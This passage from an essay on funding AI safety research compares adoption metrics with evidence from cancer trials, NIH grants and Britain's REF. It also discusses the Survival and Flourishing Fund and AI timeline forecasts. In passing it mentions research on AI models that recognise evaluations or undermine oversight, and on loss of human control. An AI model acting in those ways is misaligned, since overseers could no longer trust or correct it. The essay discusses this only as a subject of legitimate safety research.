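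For some harms, the main thing missing is adoption. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out research priorities from more than 100 contributors at companies, governments and universities. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. It describes the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images of children as comparatively mature, but still lacking common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove from a model.

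A funder working on that problem could sensibly measure progress by adoption. But if companies ignored a method that works, the funder would have reason to pay for standards or campaign for regulation, not to rate the researchers who invented it lower. The same group also wants new ways to test and control models that recognise evaluations or undermine oversight. For that work, the methods companies use today are a poor guide to what a funder should support.

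## What happened in other sciences judged by near-term use?

Long before AI safety research existed, people worried that applied research would crowd out basic research. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, wrote in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to President Truman, that basic research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected". According to Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush also endorsed a version of Gresham's law (bad money drives out good) in which applied research drives out pure research if a funder mixes the two.

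Bush was arguing from experience, and he wanted the government to set up an agency for basic research. Congress created one, the National Science Foundation, in 1950. Its history doesn't fit the strongest form of his warning. Bush would have left most applied work to industry, but since the 1970s the foundation has funded engineering partnerships with companies and programmes that help researchers found start-ups, and it still funds a great deal of basic science. However, its budget grew over those decades, so applied work could expand without taking money from other research. The warning is more plausible when the budget is fixed, as the researcher's hours are in the multitask model.

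Economists have since tested narrower versions of Bush's claim, mostly in medicine, where records of grants, trials and patents go back decades. Some of their studies can establish cause and effect, which the evidence on AI safety grants and hiring mostly can't.

### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines whether drug companies avoid projects that take a long time to reach the market. This is hard to test because nobody can observe projects that companies never start. It is easier for cancer because doctors classify patients by the organ affected and the stage of the disease, which gives a list of all the groups a company could try to treat. Each group's survival time predicts how long a trial must last, because regulators usually want proof that a drug helps patients live longer.

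Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 differed in length and in who paid for them. One, funded by a drug company, tested a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. It took three years and followed patients for a median of about 13 months. The other, funded by the US government's National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It took 18 years and followed patients for a median of nine years.

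Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and found the same pattern across the whole field.

| Patients | Share alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very low | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread widely | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention trials) | Not applicable | About 500 |

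Across 201 combinations of organ and cancer stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients in each group made the association slightly stronger.

This pattern could be harmless, since early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat and patients also benefit when good drugs arrive quickly. Delay biases research only if companies discount the future more heavily than society does. Suppose society discounts future benefits at 5 per cent a year and a company discounts its profits at 10 per cent. An extra 15-year delay then cuts a drug's value to 48 per cent for society but to 24 per cent for the company, so the company will turn down some projects that society would want.

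To find out whether delay itself was the cause, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers where companies could avoid it. For leukaemia and lymphoma, regulators accept surrogate endpoints as evidence that a drug works. These are early indicators, such as blood-cell counts, that stand in for the outcome people care about. Surrogates supported 92 per cent of drug approvals for blood cancers and 53 per cent for other cancers. Trials became scarcer as survival improved in other cancers, but not in blood cancers. Blood cancers also attracted between 59 and 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, depending on how the analysis allowed for market size.

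The deadliest blood cancers had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers. This is what one would expect if the extra trials for other blood cancers came from shorter waits, since a surrogate saves little time when patients die quickly anyway. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, even the deadliest should have had extra trials.

Companies may dislike delay no more than they should, so Budish and colleagues compared them with public funders. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6 per cent and the number of privately funded trials by about 13 per cent. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

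Public funders also ran fewer long trials, so they were only a partial remedy. They may have been following companies' lead, because many public trials test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed.

Companies may have avoided long trials because managers were impatient or because long trials use up patent protection, and it's unclear from the data which mattered more. An American patent lasts 20 years and usually starts when a company invents the drug. Ignoring extensions, a drug whose patent starts on the first day of its trial has 17 years of protection left after a three-year trial and two years left after an 18-year trial.

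The study is also limited because it counts a small trial the same as a large one, and the records identify public sponsors more reliably than private ones. But the two tests support the same conclusion, and so does the history of prevention. Of the six drugs regulators had approved to prevent cancer, four reached the market with the help of a surrogate, and the other two depended mainly on public money. The surrogate for the cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, was preventing infection with the virus that causes the disease, which takes much less time to show than a fall in cancer.

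### What made the early indicators work

The blood-cancer result gives some support to judging long-term research by a present-day measure. An accepted early indicator drew companies toward patients they would otherwise have neglected, and those patients seem to have lived longer. Survival from blood cancers improved more between 1973 and 2003 than survival from other cancers, especially where trials without such an indicator would have been long. If survival from other cancers had improved as much, Budish and colleagues estimate, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion (plausible range $7 billion to $172 billion). These estimates include more than the harm from companies' bias, because faster trials would help patients even if companies had no bias.

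Blood counts worked because doctors had good reason to believe that patients whose counts improved would live longer. Other indicators are less reliable. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without extending anyone's life. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that a bad surrogate could attract more research and save nobody. American regulators partly guard against this. Since 1992 they have approved some drugs based on a less certain surrogate, on condition that the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit.

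Finding a good indicator can itself require long-term research. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded, followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials confirmed that both were useful measures, which let companies test heart drugs in much less time. No single company had much reason to pay for Framingham, since its competitors would have benefited just as much.

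### Patient funding and failed experiments

Judging researchers at short intervals can have a similar effect. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, supports selected scientists for renewable five-year terms, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly pays for defined projects with shorter review cycles and is much less tolerant of failure at renewal.

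HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, so simply comparing them with everyone else would prove little. Azoulay and his co-authors compared about 70 new HHMI investigators with several hundred scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, then looked at how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

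HHMI support raised the number of papers by roughly 40 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent. It also produced about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. If HHMI had only been good at spotting future stars, we would expect more hits and fewer flops, so the increase in both suggests that the scientists took more risks. They also moved into subjects new to them.

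HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its interviewers may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. The investigators also gained money and prestige, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of HHMI's patience. Azoulay emphasized patience, telling MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

A simple calculation shows why the timing of reviews matters. Suppose an established method gives a researcher a 60 per cent chance of a useful result each year. A new idea has a 30 per cent chance of working, in which case it produces a useful result every year, including the first. If it fails, the researcher loses a year and returns to the old method. Over n years, the old method produces 0.6n results on average, and trying the new idea first produces

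0.3n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42.

Over five years the new idea is the better choice, with 3.18 expected results against 3 for the safe one. But if a funder decides on renewal after one year, a researcher who tries the new idea has a 70 per cent chance of having no results by then, compared with 40 per cent for one who plays safe. A researcher who needs the grant will probably play safe, even though the funder would gain more on average from the new idea.

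Over three years, though, the old method is expected to produce more results, 1.8 against 1.74. With these figures, the new idea is worth trying only if at least four years remain.

### Where patents come from

A funder also needs to know whether basic research eventually gets used. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, followed 365,380 NIH grants, almost all of those awarded between 1980 and 2007, to see which ones led to patents. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4 per cent of the grants, and most of those patents belonged to the universities and hospitals where the grantees worked. But 31 per cent of the grants funded articles that private-sector patents later cited. Patents on marketed drugs acknowledged fewer than 1 per cent of the grants but cited articles from 5 per cent.

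Labelling a grant "basic" or "applied" did little to predict whether companies would use the research. Private patents cited work from 35 per cent of grants aimed at a disease and 30 per cent of the rest. Research involving patients was no more likely to be cited than other research. Grants for topics that the NIH had specifically requested were about as likely to be cited as those that researchers proposed themselves. Work on viruses, bacteria and other simple organisms led to patents almost as often as work on animals closer to humans.

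Basic research sometimes took longer to lead to practical uses. Grants not aimed at a particular disease were slower to contribute to drug patents, but kept contributing after the contributions from disease-focused grants had levelled off. Links to patents kept accumulating for as long as 25 years, so a count taken two or three years after the grant would have missed most of them.

Li and colleagues did not set out to show that grants caused the patents. Inventors cite earlier work partly for legal reasons, and some may cite articles that did not influence them. The labels come from keywords in the grants' summaries, which are a crude guide to a scientist's aims. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) does give evidence of cause. It used quirks in the NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons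 unrelated to their promise. An earlier version of the paper estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents.

Narrower counts make applied research look far better. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* examines NIH projects connected to recently approved drugs. Applied research made up 18 per cent of these projects but 51 per cent of those that produced a patent protecting one of the drugs, so an applied project was nearly five times as likely as a basic one to yield such a patent. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Research counted as applied if it concerned the drug itself and as basic if it concerned only the drug's biological target, and research on a drug is more likely to produce a patent on that drug.

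A funder who counted only its grantees' own patents would have concluded that basic research was a poor investment, but also counting companies' citations of the grantees' articles would have shown almost no difference between basic and applied research. Adoption metrics for AI safety have the same weakness if they credit the group whose tool a company uses and ignore the earlier work that made the tool possible.

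Advocates of basic research can overstate their case too. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* reports that NIH funding contributed to 386 of the 387 drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2019, and that about 85 per cent of the $247 billion in funding went to basic research. But the search covered more than 2.5 million articles, or about 6,600 for each drug, and the NIH had helped fund 14 per cent of them. With that many articles per drug, it would be surprising if a drug had no NIH connection. The 85 per cent figure describes how the NIH spent its money and doesn't show how much basic research the drugs needed.

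### Britain's impact score

Britain has applied something close to an adoption metric to its whole university system. The Research Excellence Framework is a periodic assessment of university research that guides about £2 billion of public funding a year. Since 2014 it has scored the impact of research outside academia, which counted for 20 per cent of the result that year and 25 per cent in 2021. Universities submit case studies describing how their research changed, for example, medical practice, business or the law.

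It is hard to establish whether academics changed topics in response, because every British university came under the new rules at once, leaving no similar group for comparison, and much of the evidence consists of surveys and interviews. A review that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the government in 2016 reported concerns that the exercise encouraged safe topics and short-term work. Those concerns are weak evidence about the impact score in particular, because they covered the whole assessment and most of the score depended on publications.

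The rules also limited the pressure on individual researchers. In 2014, universities could claim credit for impact between 2008 and 2013 from research done as early as 1993. A group of 30 researchers needed only four case studies, so most members could ignore impact, and a case study could be based on a theory from 15 years earlier. Even with good evidence that British academics kept their old topics, we could therefore infer little about the effects of a metric that scored every AI safety project on its use within two years.

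### Company influence on AI research

The best-known study of narrowing in AI itself is *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos. They measured the diversity of AI research using the text of papers on a large preprint site, and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic research and received more citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other approaches to AI, on its ethical and social implications, and on uses such as health.

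This fits Bush's warning, but it doesn't show that companies caused the narrowing. Deep learning had started to beat other methods, and academics would probably have moved toward it anyway. Companies also had the data and computers to do work that universities couldn't, which gave them a good reason to specialise in it. Deep learning's success since then suggests that concentrating on it was a good choice for making AI more capable, though it was a worse one for building systems that people could understand.

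Companies' influence has probably grown since Klinger and his co-authors collected their data. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private companies, which control the data, computing power and engineering talent. Universities increasingly struggle to reproduce or challenge work on systems they cannot inspect. This difficulty would add to the lack of data that may already keep them from studying some safety questions.

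Chesterman and Loy also give a counterexample, in which a company funded long-term science. Google DeepMind paid for the work on predicting protein structures that earned two of its researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The problem had frustrated biochemists for half a century. Unlike most long-horizon safety research, though, protein prediction had a clear test of success, because researchers could compare a prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory.

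### What carries over to AI safety

The finding that applies best to AI safety is that companies avoid slow projects. Drug companies did so even though they had a huge market and an agreed way to prove that a product worked. The incentive to do long-horizon safety research is probably weaker still. A new cancer drug has many thousands of potential customers, but only a few AI companies could use a method for checking the goals of a superhuman system, and most of the people it would protect would not be paying for it. The size of the effect in cancer research does not apply to AI safety. Some of it may come from patents, which matter much less for safety methods that companies often publish, and some AI company researchers care about long-term risk for its own sake.

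The success of early indicators in medicine carries over only partly to AI safety. Researchers will probably move toward a safety problem once it has an accepted measure of progress, as they did with blood cancers. Whether their work then makes future AI systems safer depends on the measure. Doctors could check blood counts against the survival of earlier patients, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes against which to check a proxy task, so a misleading task could attract as much effort as a good one. A safety equivalent of the Framingham study would be valuable, but companies would have little reason to pay for it alone. Framingham also took decades and depended on observing many people fall ill.

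The NIH evidence is a reason to distrust early counts of adoption, and such counts could be even less reliable in AI. Li and colleagues could trace indirect use because patent law gives inventors a reason to cite the science they built on. AI companies have no similar duty to disclose which theory paper gave an engineer an idea. Li and colleagues also found that basic and applied grants did about equally well, but this is harder to apply to AI safety. Thousands of medical companies could pick up an unexpected discovery over 25 years, whereas safety research has few potential users and may not have that long.

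The case for patient funding depends most on how many attempts a researcher has time for. In the earlier calculation, where each attempt took a year, the new idea was worth trying only with at least four years left. That supports funders who avoid slow research because they expect transformative AI soon. But AI agents may make each attempt much quicker. If testing a new idea took three months, it would be worth trying with only a year left.

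## How could a funder use adoption without being steered by it?

A funder can still learn from adoption if it asks about adoption late in its assessment, and only for research that a company could reasonably be using by now.

### A procedure

The funder first estimates how likely a company is to do the same work anyway, and how much later. The funder can base a first guess on reputation, regulation and usefulness, the incentives that Delaney and colleagues used. Company researchers can improve on that guess, though a company that wants a free tool has a reason to say it doesn't plan to build one. The funder should revise the estimate at every renewal, because these incentives change.

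Next, the funder asks for evidence that suits the stage of the work. A theorist can offer a theorem, with an argument that its assumptions hold for real AI systems. Someone with an untried idea can test it on a proxy task, and someone whose method should already work can try it on a current model. The funder asks for evidence of use in practice only when a tool is finished.

Of the three hypothetical proposals introduced earlier, only A, which would make a chatbot's facts more reliable, should have to show that companies want it. Researchers can try B, a way to detect when a model knows it is being tested, on models trained to recognise tests. They could try C, a way to check AI work that humans cannot judge, by asking non-experts to use it on answers that experts have already marked. The funder and the researcher should also agree beforehand which result would end the grant. Otherwise, dropping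 the adoption requirement would also remove the discipline that its defenders value.

The funder then compares each proposal only with others that have the same time horizon, using budgets it set before reading any of them. With $10 million, it might set aside $3 million for work that companies could use now, $4 million for work that needs two to five years, and $3 million for anything slower. A proposal to prove a theorem would compete with other theory proposals instead of with a monitoring tool that already has users. Evaluators should decide which budget a proposal belongs to, because applicants will aim for the least crowded one. The funder should also be able to carry money over to the next year, or it will fund weak proposals just to use up a budget.

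Finally, for every proposal, the funder records the chance that a company will use the result within two years and the chance that a company will do the work without the grant, then checks both forecasts on a fixed date. Rejected proposals are especially useful for checking the second forecast, because the funder can see what happened without its money. Suppose it rejected 20 proposals like B, having given each a 50 per cent chance that a company would do the work. If companies have done 16 of them two years later, the chance was closer to 80 per cent, and B's score should have been 2 instead of 5. Even 80 per cent may be too low, since companies do some research in private.

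A funder should decide how it will score forecasts before it sees the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario predicting how AI would develop from 2025 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. They explained why they preferred the 65 per cent figure, but a funder that picks its scoring rule afterwards can pick the one that makes its grants look best.

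Adoption forecasts are less useful for long-horizon work, because nearly all of them will be close to zero and correct. For that work, the funder can forecast nearer-term events, such as whether another group will find a serious flaw in a theorem within a year.

### A fund that lets its evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, already does part of this. It gives several evaluators separate influence over the money instead of looking for proposals that everyone likes. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators, six on a Main Track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. For each application, every evaluator specified a curve showing how valuable each additional dollar would be, and Tallinn specified similar curves for how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. An algorithm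 then goes round the evaluators in turn and directs money to whatever each of them values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Suppose three evaluators score a theory project 9, 1 and 1 and a monitoring tool 5, 6 and 6. The tool has the higher average, 5.7 to 3.7. If the evaluators instead take turns choosing what to fund, the one who gave the theory project a 9 can fund it, even though the other two rated it poorly.

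The 2025 results fit this description. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a group that applies ideas about biological and social systems to AI, while the Freedom Track recommended about $1 million. The fund also added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's views. It recommended nothing for PIBBSS, perhaps partly because the Freedom Track had already met the group's needs. Theorists did reasonably well too. The Eisenstat Research Program, the Agent Foundations Field Network and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory together received recommendations of almost $1 million, about 3 per cent of the round, though no AI company had an obvious product use for their work.

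The fund has been much worse at keeping to budgets set in advance. It expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the track recommended $13.99 million. The whole round came to $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund said evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the division between tracks meant less. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the Freedom Track also exceeded its estimate the year before, by a smaller amount.

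These were estimates rather than caps, so nobody broke a rule. The tracks also represented values, not time horizons. But a funder that wants to protect long-horizon research would need to set fixed minimums for it, because evaluators who can shift money between budgets will move it toward whatever excites them. That flexibility helped PIBBSS in 2025, but it could just as easily help product-aligned work in another year.

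Letting one enthusiast fund a project also makes it easier to fund something harmful or foolish. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed the grant. A funder could let a large majority block a grant, but an easy veto would bring back the need for consensus that the design is meant to avoid.

Another weakness is that evaluators have too little time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a former evaluator calls the basic idea attractive but its implementation bad. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. That is too little time to judge an unfamiliar theory, so a familiar name probably counts for a lot.

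Favouritism can enter when a funder stops relying on metrics. A count of adoptions may measure the wrong thing, but it does not depend on whether the evaluator knows the applicant. Long-horizon research is especially vulnerable to favouritism because few people can assess it and most of them know one another. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that staff connections can provide useful context but also create real or apparent conflicts.

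The 2025 SFF round shows how hard this is for outsiders to judge. Two of the Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the round recommended $1.6 million. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track, where neither was an evaluator, so the figures are not evidence that they directed money to their own organisation. But three of the twelve evaluators were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their connections.

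A funder could require evaluators to record what they expect from each grant. After a few years, it could check whether any of them had been consistently too optimistic about friends' projects and, if so, defer less to that person.

### How much time is left?

The hardest part is deciding how much money each horizon should get, because that depends on when AI systems will be able to do most research themselves. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their definition is, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before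 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They published quickly and acknowledged that there could be modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations also put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

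Other forecasts are longer. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *broad timelines* gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five.

Forecasts have also moved a lot within a single year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and in November the group changed its forecast sharply. A funder that rebuilt its portfolio after each update would have started and stopped projects that need years. It would do better to review its split between time horizons on a fixed schedule and honour the grants it has already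 made.

Short forecasts give funders a reason to avoid slow research, because its results may arrive too late to matter.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. AI researchers will need direction, and people can direct them only toward ideas that people already understand reasonably well. People could therefore give an AI system an unfinished research plan to work on, even if human researchers would have needed decades to complete it. Without such plans, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which safety research to do. Nesov thought this favored agent foundations in particular, since research on interpretability or control more plausibly has short-term uses.

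People replying to Nesov asked who would give the instructions. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a company's AI researchers will probably pursue a plan only if the company's leaders, or the AI systems they defer to, think it is worth pursuing. He concluded that long-horizon researchers should work on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their research would help. If Jurkovic is right, company opinion matters even for theory, but leaders only need to respect a plan, which is a much weaker requirement than using it in a product.

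John Wentworth disagreed because he expected several companies to keep selling access to nearly their best models, which outside researchers could then use to work on any plan they liked. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop offering their strongest models to the public. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from British government testers suggests that even well-connected outsiders cannot count on access.

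Another participant, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but estimated that short timelines make long-horizon work about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory can't be spent on monitoring existing models or on policy. A mistaken theory could also mislead the AI systems that inherit it. Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning, because Nesov's argument gives theorists a reason to continue what they already enjoy doing. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

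A funder also shouldn't plan only for the most likely date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both the probability of each scenario and how much good a strategy would do in it. Suppose a funder gives a 70 per cent chance to AI researchers arriving within two years and 30 per cent to a later date. If a theory grant would do four times as much good in the later scenario, that scenario contributes 1.2 units of expected value and the early one 0.7, so most of the grant's expected value comes from the less likely scenario. The *broad timelines* contributor thinks short timelines usually matter more, because they are riskier, more neglected and easier to plan for. Both could be right about different grants, since policy work inside a company might matter most next year and theory might matter most in ten years.

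### Does early safety knowledge do more good?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) gives a separate reason to act early. It presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and serving customers. Over 18 months, the company's AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At every moment there is some chance of a catastrophe, which Gan takes to be a permanent loss of human control. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S).

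Each addition to S reduces all the danger still to come, so it does more good early than late. Gan puts a quarter of the danger in the first half of the AI's capability gains and the rest in the second half. At full speed, with little safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Suppose a discovery halves all later danger. If the company has it from the start, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If it arrives halfway through the capability gains, the chance falls only to 58 per cent, and if it arrives at the end, the chance stays at 75 per cent.

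The timing of safety work also matters, even when customers give up the same amount of service overall. In Gan's example, they give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the company uses a constant 14.8 per cent of its computing power for safety, the risk falls to 57.7 per cent. If it starts with more than a third and cuts back to 5 per cent by the halfway point, the risk falls to 51 per cent.

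These figures depend on strong assumptions. Gan takes the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The model has one regulated company, and the danger ends when its AI outperforms top experts. Safety knowledge never goes out of date in the model, although in practice a fix for today's chatbot may not work on a much stronger model. A month of safety work with a given share of computing power also produces as much knowledge at the start as at the end.

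That last assumption conflicts with Nesov's argument. Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times as fast by the end, but gives safety research no similar boost. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period before the advice to start heavily and cut back could reverse, and the company might do better to wait. People who expect AI systems to do most safety research within two years could easily expect a bigger increase.

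Gan's model is about computing power inside a company, so it doesn't show which grants a charity should make. It does support paying for usable safety results soon instead of saving the money. An unfinished theory has no value in the model, because knowledge counts only when it reduces danger. A long-horizon plan would be worth funding only if it made later AI researchers much more productive.

### The three proposals with a deadline

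Proposals A, B and C originally scored 0.6, 5 and 7.6 by expected counterfactual value, which put C first. Now suppose the chance that the result arrives in time to matter is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C. Multiplying the scores by these chances gives 0.6, 4.5 and about 2.3, so B leads. Adding a deadline therefore does not justify ranking the proposals by adoption, because A is still last.

To rank C above B, the funder would need a different estimate for at least one of them. The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the two proposals to tie.

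| Estimate | Value in the example | Value at which C ties with B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that C's result arrives in time | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| Chance that C works | 2% | 3.9% |
| Value of C if it works | 400 | 790 |
| Chance that B works | 25% | 13% |
| Chance that a company would do B anyway | 50% | 75% |

Longer forecasts alone may not be enough to put C ahead of B. If C needs five years and the deadline is the automation of AI research, C has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time on the *broad timelines* figures. Its score is then 3.8, still below B's. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast should probably put the chance below 30 per cent, unless they expect governments or companies to slow AI development.

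But smaller changes could together put C ahead of B. If C had a 45 per cent chance of arriving in time and a 3 per cent chance of working, it would score about 5.1. The order of B and C is therefore much less certain than A's position at the bottom.

On Nesov's argument, AI researchers might finish C from the written plan in the 70 per cent of cases where human researchers run out of time. C ties with B if they do so in about 42 per cent of those cases. For that to happen, someone must give them the computing power, the plan must be good enough to help, and the work must finish before the danger arrives. If these conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 75 per cent. The grant also makes no difference in these cases if the AI researchers would have thought of C anyway. Applying Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold reduction to C's original score would leave it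 at 0.76, barely ahead of A.

A funder with separate budgets for each horizon doesn't have to settle this before acting. It could pay for B and also spend a small part of its long-horizon budget on six months of work to write up C as a detailed plan. Current AI agents could then attempt the plan's first steps with and without the write-up. If the write-up didn't help them, the funder would have much less reason to expect it to help later agents.
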